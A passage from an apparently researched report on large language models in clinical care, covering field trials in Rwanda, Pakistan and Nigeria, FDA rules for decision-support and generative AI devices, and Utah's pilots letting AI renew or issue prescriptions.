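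The raters seem to have preferred long, structured answers. The GPs wrote briefly and scored worst on omissions, with 3.38, but a health worker treating a sick child might find a short answer more useful. The questions were also unusually complete. The workers had attended a one-day workshop on how to describe a case, and nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 questions because they were inaudible, badly structured or missing essential facts. In earlier tests, models lost much of their accuracy when they had to ask for the facts themselves.

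An LLM's answer cost less than half a US cent, compared with $5.43 for a GP's, though the researchers think consulting fees inflated the GP figure. If every community health worker in Rwanda asked an LLM one question each working day, the answers would cost about $66,000 a year at the Kinyarwanda price. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that having experts check them all would cost more than $13 million, even at a tenth of what the study paid its raters. A programme could check a random sample instead, which would reveal common errors but not protect each patient.

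A follow-up study was designed to record 800 real consultations in two Rwandan districts and test whether an LLM could improve decisions about whom to refer. This is a better test because it starts from what a patient tells a health worker.

### Doctors in Pakistan and health workers in Nigeria

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, the Pakistani trial that Cusacovich and colleagues cited, tested LLM use by fully qualified doctors. The 58 doctors worked through up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those with GPT-4o and conventional resources scored 71.4%, and those with conventional resources alone scored 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (22.8 to 32.2), far larger than the two points in Goh's American trial.

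LUMS, the Lahore university where the lead researcher works, presents the trial as evidence that training is essential. But every doctor had taken the 20-hour course, as in Qazi's trial of flawed advice, so the course's effect is unknown. The Pakistani doctors also had more room to improve than the American doctors, who had scored 74% without AI. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, but doctors did better than the model in 31% of cases, often because the model had missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances.

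Abaluck and colleagues tested an LLM with real patients rather than written cases. At two clinics in the city of Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker took a history, wrote a care plan, received the LLM's comments and revised the plan. A doctor on site then examined and treated the patient independently, so the LLM's advice never affected anyone's care. Afterwards the doctor rated both versions of the worker's plan without knowing which was which. The researchers used ratings from only the last 491 visits because a software error had put the plans in a fixed order before that.

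The workers liked the advice and, after receiving it, changed the diagnosis in 41% of cases and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes rated the revised plans more highly, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also showed no clear benefit. The advice led workers to drop some malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of cases they detected.

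The LLM averaged 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third of them. They chose recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's only slightly more often than they would have by chance, so they did little to filter out the model's mistakes.

Missing information explains part of the result. When the researchers gave the LLM the symptoms that the doctor had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the doctors'. The workers also saw some patients they would not normally treat, and said they would have referred 77% of them to a doctor. A better model or a narrower range of patients might improve the result. Even so, the study weakens the case for judging such tools by their effect on notes, the measure on which the Nairobi tool had looked most successful.

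### Horizon1000 and other large programmes

Funders are expanding the use of these tools while the evidence is still mixed. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a programme meant to bring AI to 1,000 primary care clinics in Africa and the communities around them by 2028. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support (Fortune, 2026). The programme was to start in Rwanda and later extend to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*.

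The commitment comes to $50,000 per clinic. A clinic with 15,000 visits a year would spend $600 a year on the model if it cost $0.04 per patient, as Penda's did. Most of the money could then go to computers, connections, training and support, which is where the field studies suggest clinics will need it.

In September 2026 the foundation announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over two years on access to AI (allAfrica, *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI*, 2026). Some of the money is for farmers and teachers. The foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said that more efficient care through AI cannot replace the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*, 2026). Finding more tuberculosis, for example, does little good if the clinic has lost its supply of drugs to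 treat it.

Horizon1000 could also produce the evidence that smaller studies have lacked. Detecting a modest fall in treatment failure would take 40,000 to 50,000 patients by the earlier estimate, and somewhat more if whole clinics were randomised. Most trials can't recruit that many, but 1,000 clinics could do so with fewer than 100 patients each. The clinics can't all start at once, so the organisers could choose the order at random and compare patients at clinics that already have the tools with patients at clinics still waiting.

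## What United States device law requires

A company that wants to sell diagnostic software in the United States must first work out whether the law treats the software as a medical device. If it does, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software and usually reviews it before sale. If it doesn't, the company can sell the software without giving the FDA any evidence that it works.

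Under federal law, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, even if it is only software. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some decision support software from this definition.

### Which decision support is exempt

Software must meet all four criteria in the Cures Act to be exempt. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It issued this guidance on January 6 and reissued it with a small correction on January 29. The guidance is not legally binding. It applies to each function separately, so one product can have both regulated and unregulated parts.

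| Criterion | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image or signal | Using a radiologist's written report | Reading the X-ray itself |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using a potassium result or a clinical guideline | Using information from sources that nobody can verify |
| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Ranking tests for a doctor to consider | Advising a patient |
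| 4. The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely primarily on it | Listing treatments with the sources and patient data behind them | Raising an alarm for a possible stroke |

Criterion 1 keeps software under regulation if it reads mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs or ECGs, or if it analyzes what the FDA calls patterns, meaning repeated measurements of a signal. An exempt program may use a single glucose result from a laboratory but not the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor. One argument for treating images and signals differently is that doctors often can't check the software's interpretation. They can compare a written finding with the patient, but they can't see a weak heart in an ECG.

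Under criterion 3, a health professional is anyone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body, including nurses and technologists. A tool for volunteers without such a credential would therefore be a device, even if it gave the same advice as one for health professionals.

The FDA recommends that makers meet criterion 4 by describing in plain language how they developed and tested the software, which patient data it uses, and what is missing from a particular patient's record. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check how it reached its recommendation. The FDA gives sepsis alarms as an example of a regulated device, but Epic's original sepsis model had no FDA clearance.

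The FDA cites automation bias as a reason for criterion 4, but in the experiments on wrong advice, explanations and citations gave clinicians only limited protection against that bias.

### When software gives a single recommendation

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the agency was imposing conditions that were not in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

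Under the 2026 guidance, a specific diagnostic output still fails criterion 3, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. A program that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values may therefore give a doctor a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. The FDA applies the same policy to software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but not the risk in the next 24 hours. FDA staff explained at a March town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the 24-hour prediction fails criterion 4.

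Spitzer's experiment with radiologists produced no evidence that a list of diagnoses is safer than a single one. The FDA has relaxed its distinction between the two, which had little evidence to support it.

However, the new condition is hard to apply because, as the National Law Review points out, the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The software's certainty is a poor guide, since the models in Wind's radiology test repeated dangerous wrong answers almost as consistently as correct ones. A company that relies on this leniency has less legal protection than one whose software meets all four criteria, because its product is still a device and the FDA could change the enforcement policy without a new law.

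### One model in three products

Suppose a company builds three products on one LLM that can read text and images. A 60-year-old man has a dark spot on his back that has been growing for three months.

| Product | Input | User | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text adviser | Written description of the spot | Doctor | Exempt if it meets criterion 4 |
| Photo reader | Photograph of the spot | Doctor | Device, because it fails criterion 1 |
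| Patient app | Written description of the spot | Patient | Device, because it fails criterion 3 |

The doctor using the text adviser types in the patient's age, the size of the spot and how it has changed. The software lists melanoma and some harmless growths, with the evidence for each. It uses ordinary medical information, offers options to a professional and supports a decision that leaves the doctor time to check the reasoning. If it also discloses what criterion 4 requires, the company needs no clearance.

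The photo reader could produce the same list for the same doctor and still be a device. Better explanations would not exempt it, because the law exempts only software that meets all four criteria. An ordinary snapshot would not exempt it either, because the FDA counts any photograph as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose.

The patient app takes the same text input as the text adviser, but its user is not a health professional. The FDA chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk patient software, but an app that advises someone whether a spot might be cancer is unlikely to qualify.

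These classifications don't take the model's accuracy into account. The text adviser might be the least accurate of the three, because it relies on how well the doctor describes the spot, but it is the only one that can avoid FDA review. The argument for exempting it depends on the doctor being able to catch its mistakes.

The man could also ask a general chatbot. The FDA doesn't currently oversee these products, according to MedTech Dive, although patients use them for medical advice. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that asking them for medical advice was one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

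### Three routes to market

A device maker usually must get the FDA's permission through one of three routes. The fees below applied in the year that ended on September 30, 2026, and the FDA adjusts them every October. The lower fee is for companies with annual sales of up to $100 million.

| Route | Kind of device | What the maker must show | Standard fee | Reduced fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that earlier device | $26,067 | $6,517 |
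| De Novo | New, with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, given suitable controls | $173,782 | $43,446 |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, with clinical evidence | $579,272 | $144,818 |

Substantial equivalence means the new device has the same intended use as an earlier one, called the predicate, and is as safe and effective. The technology may differ if it does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. A company can often show substantial equivalence with stored images, without a trial in patients.

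Nearly all AI devices take this route. Of the 691 that the FDA had authorised by 2023, 96.7% went through 510(k), 2.9% through De Novo and 0.4% through PMA, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) shows the same pattern, with 84 clearances through 510(k) and two De Novo authorisations between April and June.

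The testing behind a 510(k) varies widely. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6% of the devices it covers had a formal clinical trial and 68.6% had an analysis of existing patient data. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

### How IDx-DR gained permission to act alone

IDx-DR had no predicate because no earlier device had reported a diagnosis of diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker therefore used the De Novo route, and the FDA authorised it in April 2018. The main evidence was a primary care trial, run under conditions close to ordinary use, in which the software exceeded accuracy targets set in advance.

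The FDA also limited the permission to adults aged 22 or older who had diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinal damage, and it specified the camera. The software could refer the patient to an eye specialist, recommend another test in 12 months or report that the images were too poor to read, but it did not choose a treatment.

With the authorisation, the FDA created a new category of device and set special controls for it. Makers must provide clinical data on accuracy, train users to take adequate photographs and test whether the training works. In 2020, the FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, through a 510(k) with IDx-DR as the predicate. The special controls applied to EyeArt too, so a device going through a 510(k) may still need substantial clinical evidence if the FDA requires it for that category.

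### How the FDA approves planned updates

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission. This requirement suits scanners better than software, which its maker may want to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve certain changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes, how it will make and test them, and their possible benefits and risks.

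For example, the maker of a retinal program might want to add a second camera. It could commit to testing the updated software on 1,000 new photographs and releasing it only if sensitivity stays above 87% and specificity above 90%. The maker can release an update that passes without another submission, but can't use the plan to release one that fails.

The FDA accepted such plans as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and Congress gave them an explicit legal basis in 2022. They are still uncommon. Innolitics found references to them in 12 of the 86 authorisations from the second quarter of 2026.

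### Why evidence costs weigh on cheap tools

The number of patients a trial needs depends on the disease and on how precisely the researchers must measure accuracy, not on the product's price. A maker that earns little from each test therefore has to sell many more tests to recover the cost of the trial.

The next table shows how many tests a company must sell to recover the cost of its evidence and the FDA fee. It uses the reduced fees and invented evidence costs. For the De Novo route, the company runs a trial with 900 participants at $1,000 each. For the 510(k) route, it spends $100,000 on a study of stored images.

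| Margin per test after running costs | De Novo | 510(k) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 1,887,000 | 213,000 |
| $5 | 189,000 | 21,300 |
| $50 | 18,900 | 2,130 |

At 50 cents a test, the De Novo product would need about 940 clinics to test 2,000 patients each. Waiving the application fee would reduce the total cost by less than 5%, because the trial accounts for most of it. Device makers also paid an annual registration fee of $11,423 in 2026, equal to the earnings from nearly 23,000 of these tests.

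These costs give companies a reason to find a predicate or stay within the exemption. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Public or charitable funding for a shared trial would help cheap tools more than lower fees would.

A clinic in Kenya or Rwanda does not need the FDA's permission to use a program. But companies often use FDA clearance to help sell products abroad, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues report in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026). Buyers there may pay for a product backed by American evidence that has little bearing on their own patients.

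### How many cleared devices have trial evidence

Abulibdeh and colleagues reviewed every AI device they could identify that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial, meaning one planned before its data were collected. Twelve had posted results on the trial register and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices (0.2%) had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as death, serious illness or quality of life.

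Of the 34 trials, 25 had 500 participants or fewer, 23 took place only in the United States, and 32 had company sponsors.

The review probably undercounts trials. The researchers found trial registrations through links in the FDA's 510(k) summaries, which can't include trials that began after the summaries were written. For example, the MASAI trial started in 2021, but the FDA first cleared Transpara, the mammography program used in the trial, in 2018. The researchers also searched for publications using terms such as mortality and complications, which could have missed trials that measured diagnoses. They acknowledge that they did not search systematically for unregistered studies and could not read every summary.

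Other researchers, using broader definitions, found more evidence. MedTech Dive describes an earlier study by Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues that found 148 AI devices had been tested prospectively, 22 of them in randomised trials. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that 505 of 903 AI devices had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. The table in the 2026 review lists four of its 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective, so the figure of 34 is doubtful. By all of these counts, most devices have no randomised trial.

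The review also doesn't compare AI devices with other devices, so it can't show that the evidence for AI devices is unusually weak. It cites Epic's original sepsis model and IBM's Watson for Oncology as failures after authorisation, though the FDA had cleared neither. It also cites a more relevant study by Lee and colleagues of 950 authorised AI devices. About 6% of the devices were associated with recalls, and nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

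A common defence of the FDA, stated in 2 Minute Medicine's *FDA-Cleared AI Devices Rarely Have Patient Outcome Data*, is that clearance and clinical validation assess different things. This is a good defence of many individual decisions, because some AI devices sharpen a scan or measure an organ, and a trial of death rates would be a poor way to test them. Requiring such a trial for every product would also make the problem of fixed costs much worse.

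The defence is weaker when hospitals or insurers treat clearance as evidence that patients will benefit. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that insurers pay for cleared devices without requiring evidence of better outcomes, so companies have little reason to look for it.

The proposal would require testing on stored data before clearance, then a prospective study of at least 500 people, and finally a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patient outcomes. But 2,000 people is often far too few to settle whether a tool improves health. The Nairobi trial was more than four times that size and still inconclusive. The requirement could therefore impose a large cost without answering the question.

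### A doctor's exam for generative AI

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a policy proposal, and the paper leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. These devices are hard for the agency to regulate because an LLM can receive and produce far more kinds of text than anyone could test.

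The FDA suggests judging a product's risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving general information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting entirely alone.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples of how risk varies. Advice to use hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash is low risk, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain is high risk, even though the software only provides information. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment on its own in a stroke patient. Adding "talk to your doctor" to directive advice would not make it less directive.

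The axes don't match the Cures Act criteria. A text adviser for doctors could give advice with serious consequences and still be exempt, while a patient app with a trivial purpose could be a device. Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves open which generative products are devices and how the risk levels relate to the existing device classes.

For devices it regulates, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on doctors' training and licensing. A maker would first test the finished product, not just the underlying LLM, on up to ten kinds of ability. These include recognising emergencies, staying within its intended role, expressing uncertainty, asking useful questions, calculating doses and working equally well for different groups of patients. Missing an emergency would count as a failure, and so would sending everyone to hospital.

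The maker might then have to confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five options, in order of increasing rigour:

- tests on existing records of real patients
- use in a clinic with the output hidden from those giving care
- consultations with actors
- clinicians' review of the output in real cases
- a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial

These tests address several weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks, such as giving the model all the facts at the start. But a tool for doctors also needs some evidence from doctors using it, and running it in a clinic with its output hidden from them does not provide that.

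The FDA is also open to LLMs grading the answers, if they are independent of the device maker and the model developer. In the first Nairobi study, an LLM rated the tool more favorably than physicians did, which is a reason for caution. A maker would need to compare an LLM grader's ratings with clinicians' on a sample of cases, including cases where the two are likely to disagree.

### Monitoring instead of evidence before sale

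The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers could repeat the original tests regularly, have independent clinicians review a sample of outputs, and watch for changes in performance.

RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, health care providers and device companies, among others. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports relying less on studies before sale and more on monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before sale tests only one frozen version, at the company's expense and before the company has any revenue, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted.

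That would help makers of cheap tools by turning part of a fixed cost into one that grows with sales. But monitoring finds problems after patients have been exposed to them, and rare errors take many reviews to find. If one output in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, a clinician who reads 500 random outputs has a 39% chance of seeing one. A 95% chance requires reading about 3,000. If the device produces 100,000 outputs during the review, about 100 will contain such mistakes. Monitoring is therefore a better substitute for evidence about small, gradual changes than for evidence about rare, severe harm.

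Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA will make the exchange, because it has offered something similar for other devices and been reluctant to follow through. Lenz also objects that the agency has not explained how makers should set standards for a device with such varied outputs. Owens welcomes the attention to monitoring but considers current standards too loose, and says vendors don't always ensure that their products keep working well.

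Groups representing health care providers want makers, not doctors, to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. They argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Holding makers responsible would especially help small hospitals, which are less likely to test software themselves. But hospitals would still have to report outcomes, because a maker can't see everything that happens to a patient after its software gives advice.

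A device maker may not control the model, because many products run on another company's LLM, which that company can change. The FDA has suggested a confidential file in which LLM developers could voluntarily describe their models and commit to giving notice of updates. Device makers could refer to the file, but would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective. The agency acknowledges that LLM developers have little incentive to take part.

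### Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device

After the discussion paper appeared, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. However, McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that UpDoc had already announced, in June 2026, clearance of what it called the first medical software with an LLM that communicates with patients.

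The two statements may differ only in what they count as generative. In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc's product, which uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. Innolitics explains that the product uses an LLM for conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath. The clearance is a precedent for using an LLM in a tightly limited device, but not for letting one diagnose freely.

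Other recent announcements are easy to misread. In September 2026, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. According to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, the software detects and locates abnormalities, which ordinary classifiers also do. Another product, Cognita Chest X-Ray, does generate text by drafting a report. *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation* (Hall, 2026) reports that it has a breakthrough designation. This designation gives the maker closer contact with the FDA during development but no permission to sell the product.

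The FDA is also letting some companies collect data from patients before authorisation, through a pilot called TEMPO. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone. By early December 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any LLM to make open-ended diagnoses. Covington expects that formal guidance on generative devices could take months or years.

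## Acting without a doctor, and the rules outside federal device law

A company that may legally sell diagnostic software usually can't let it treat patients by itself, because in most places only a licensed professional may diagnose disease and prescribe medicine. In the United States, each state issues the licences, and under federal law a pharmacy may dispense a prescription drug only on a licensed practitioner's order. IDx-DR, the eye software, avoids this problem because a clinic orders the test and the software does not choose a treatment. In January 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill in Congress that would count AI as a practitioner if the FDA had authorised it and the state agreed.

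Licensing rules can be loosened while still requiring a professional. Since 2024, pharmacists in England have treated seven common conditions, including shingles and simple urinary infections, under written protocols, without a doctor's prescription. A program could follow such a protocol too, but English law requires a registered professional to apply it. Utah is testing the use of software to do the professional's work.

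### Utah's prescribing pilots

In 2024, Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency in charge of the rule must agree, the first period can last up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice.

The first prescribing pilot went to Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines for $4 each. The software confirms the patient's identity, asks about their health and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It then sends the renewal to a pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a patient on a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

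Doctors must approve the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before the pharmacy receives them, and they check the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, they review a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The original agreement required only 250 approvals in total. With 190 medicines on the list, advance review could have ended after an average of 1.3 renewals per medicine. Utah has since changed that rule and removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, a heart-rhythm medicine that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

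In the pilot that Nolla Health began in October 2026, the AI goes further by diagnosing acne and issuing the first prescription. It uses photographs of the face and the patient's answers to choose from a short list of approved creams and gels. It must turn away patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports the company's plan for loosening review, which differs from the state's description of how such pilots work.

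| Stage | Nolla's plan | The state's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| 2 | The AI prescribes and a doctor reviews its decisions daily, up to 500 patients | Doctors review decisions weekly, after at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions |
| 3 | Doctors review a sample every week | Doctors audit at least 10% every month |

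The state's version is stricter at the start but looser later, so a faulty update could affect a month's patients instead of a week's before an audit.

### What the published figures show

Most of the public data come from Doctronic. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises figures that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. The rest may include patients who were ineligible or gave up, as well as those who went to a doctor.

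In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. That would be at least 2.2% of the renewals the AI completed, or 0.6% of all requests. A doctor could still stop an unsafe renewal during the first phase, so neither percentage is an injury rate.

Doctronic reports 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. The agreement figure alone is weak evidence of safety. If doctors would approve 97% of requests, a program that approved everything would match them 97% of the time and catch none of the unsafe requests. A better measure is the share of requests doctors would refuse that the AI also stops. The same measure is needed to interpret Nolla's figure of more than 96% agreement, which predates the pilot.

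About three months after Doctronic's launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefit because it had postponed most of those measurements until later phases.

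Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state. In October 2026 Utah also announced that it would work with outside evaluators, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. This partly answers an earlier criticism from Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor. She was concerned that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

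### The dispute over refills

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it began. They argued that every refill requires a professional to reconsider the dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who skip this step can stay on poor treatment for years.

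In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the state refused to stop Doctronic's prescription renewals because a doctor was still approving every one. That was a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, in which the pharmacy receives the renewal before any doctor sees it.

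Nonalgorithmic reports that Jaiswal and colleagues, writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found no public evidence that Doctronic's system has access to laboratory results or doctors' notes. Levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, both require blood tests for safe use. The agreement requires the AI to pass complicated cases to a doctor, but it can't respond to an abnormal result that is missing from its input. The problem resembles the language models' failures on incomplete histories, and connecting the system to the patient's record would help more than a better model.

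State officials hope the pilot will lower costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve rural doctors, according to Fortune (2026). The Center for Data Innovation argues that a supervised pilot lets the state measure these effects and decide in advance who is responsible. This argument is reasonable, because going without blood pressure tablets for a month is also risky. But patients choose whether to sign up, so the pilot can't show whether they do better than similar patients who renew their prescriptions in the usual way. Utah could find out by offering the service to a randomly chosen half of the eligible patients at some clinics, then comparing missed doses, blood tests and hospital admissions between the two groups.

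Utah also can't waive federal law. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the agency's permission. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device. Under the FDA's criteria it probably is, because it analyses photographs and its users are patients.

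### What 100 or 500 clean cases can establish

Suppose doctors check all of Nolla's first 100 cases and find no harmful error. If the AI makes such an error with probability *p* in each case, the chance of *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *p* that makes this chance 5%. This rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

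| Cases with no harmful error | Highest compatible rate | Chance of such a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 29% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

If the app went on to treat 10,000 people, a pilot of 100 cases without a harmful error would be compatible with up to 300 harmful errors, and a pilot of 500 such cases with up to 60. To support an error rate of no more than 1 in 10,000, the pilot would need about 30,000 cases without a harmful error.

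How much this matters depends on the harm. A limit of 0.6% is reassuring if the error is prescribing a cream that irritates the skin, but much less so if it is overlooking a pregnancy or mistaking another disease for acne. For Doctronic, the limit of 1.2% after 250 error-free renewals applies to a whole group of medicines, and the errors could be concentrated in one drug that few of the 250 patients took.

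The rule also depends on reviewers noticing every error. Doctors who see the AI's choice first may accept its mistakes, as radiologists did with wrong mammogram ratings. It is safer for reviewers to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. Even then, the review covers only what the patient reported, and a patient who reacts badly to a medicine may go to another clinic without telling the company.

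The agreement targets are imprecise for the same reason. A system that matches doctors in 95 of 100 cases could have a true agreement rate from 89% to 98%. Legion Health, which has a separate Utah pilot for psychiatric medicines, must exceed 98% agreement on its first 250 renewals and 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Legion could pass both tests with up to 13 disagreements, and how serious they were would matter more than the total.

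Doctors find rare errors more slowly when they review only a sample of prescriptions. If they review one in ten, the AI has to issue 30,000 before they have read 3,000. Utah could keep reviewing every case in which the patient reports a new symptom or takes a riskier medicine, and sample only the rest.

### Payment for a reading no doctor makes

Patients in both Utah pilots pay the company directly, so neither company needs an insurer's agreement. Nolla charges from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). These prices leave little money to pay a doctor. At an assumed $120 an hour, a doctor's two-minute check costs $4, which is Doctronic's whole fee. The companies therefore have a strong financial reason to reach the later phases. Utah says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor, but that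 is difficult to achieve when the company pays for the doctor's time.

Clinics that use autonomous software usually need a billing code, and American clinics have had one for automated reading of retinal photographs, CPT code 92229, since 2021. The payment covers equipment and staff but no doctor's work, and Medicare has paid roughly $40 to $50 per examination. Kevin Wu and colleagues found only about 15,000 claims for these readings in a large American database up to mid-2023. Clinics that billed for medical AI were more often in wealthy, urban areas with teaching hospitals, so a billing code doesn't by itself bring a cheap test to places that lack specialists.

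Whether the insurer saves money depends on how many patients were already seeing a specialist. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with diabetes have an AI reading at $45 each, and 250 of them then need a specialist's examination at $150 each.

| | All had specialist examinations before | Half had them before |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's cost before | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Insurer's cost with AI | $82,500 | $82,500 |
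| Specialists' income before | $150,000 | $75,000 |
| Specialists' income with AI | $37,500 | $37,500 |

In the right-hand column the insurer pays $7,500 more, but twice as many people have their eyes checked. The extra spending may be a very good use of money. Specialists lose income in both cases unless they fill the freed appointments with other patients. The primary care clinic gains only if the $45 exceeds the maker's fee plus the clinic's own costs.

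A cheap renewal can likewise replace a paid visit, so doctors have a financial interest in opposing it. Their argument about missed check-ups may still be right. Mello also notes that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals lose a chance to get preventive care.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

American malpractice law compares a doctor's conduct with that of a competent colleague. A doctor may be liable for following wrong advice if a competent colleague would have spotted the error, or for overriding correct advice if rejecting it was unreasonable. Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not settled how these principles apply to AI, mostly because few patients have brought claims.

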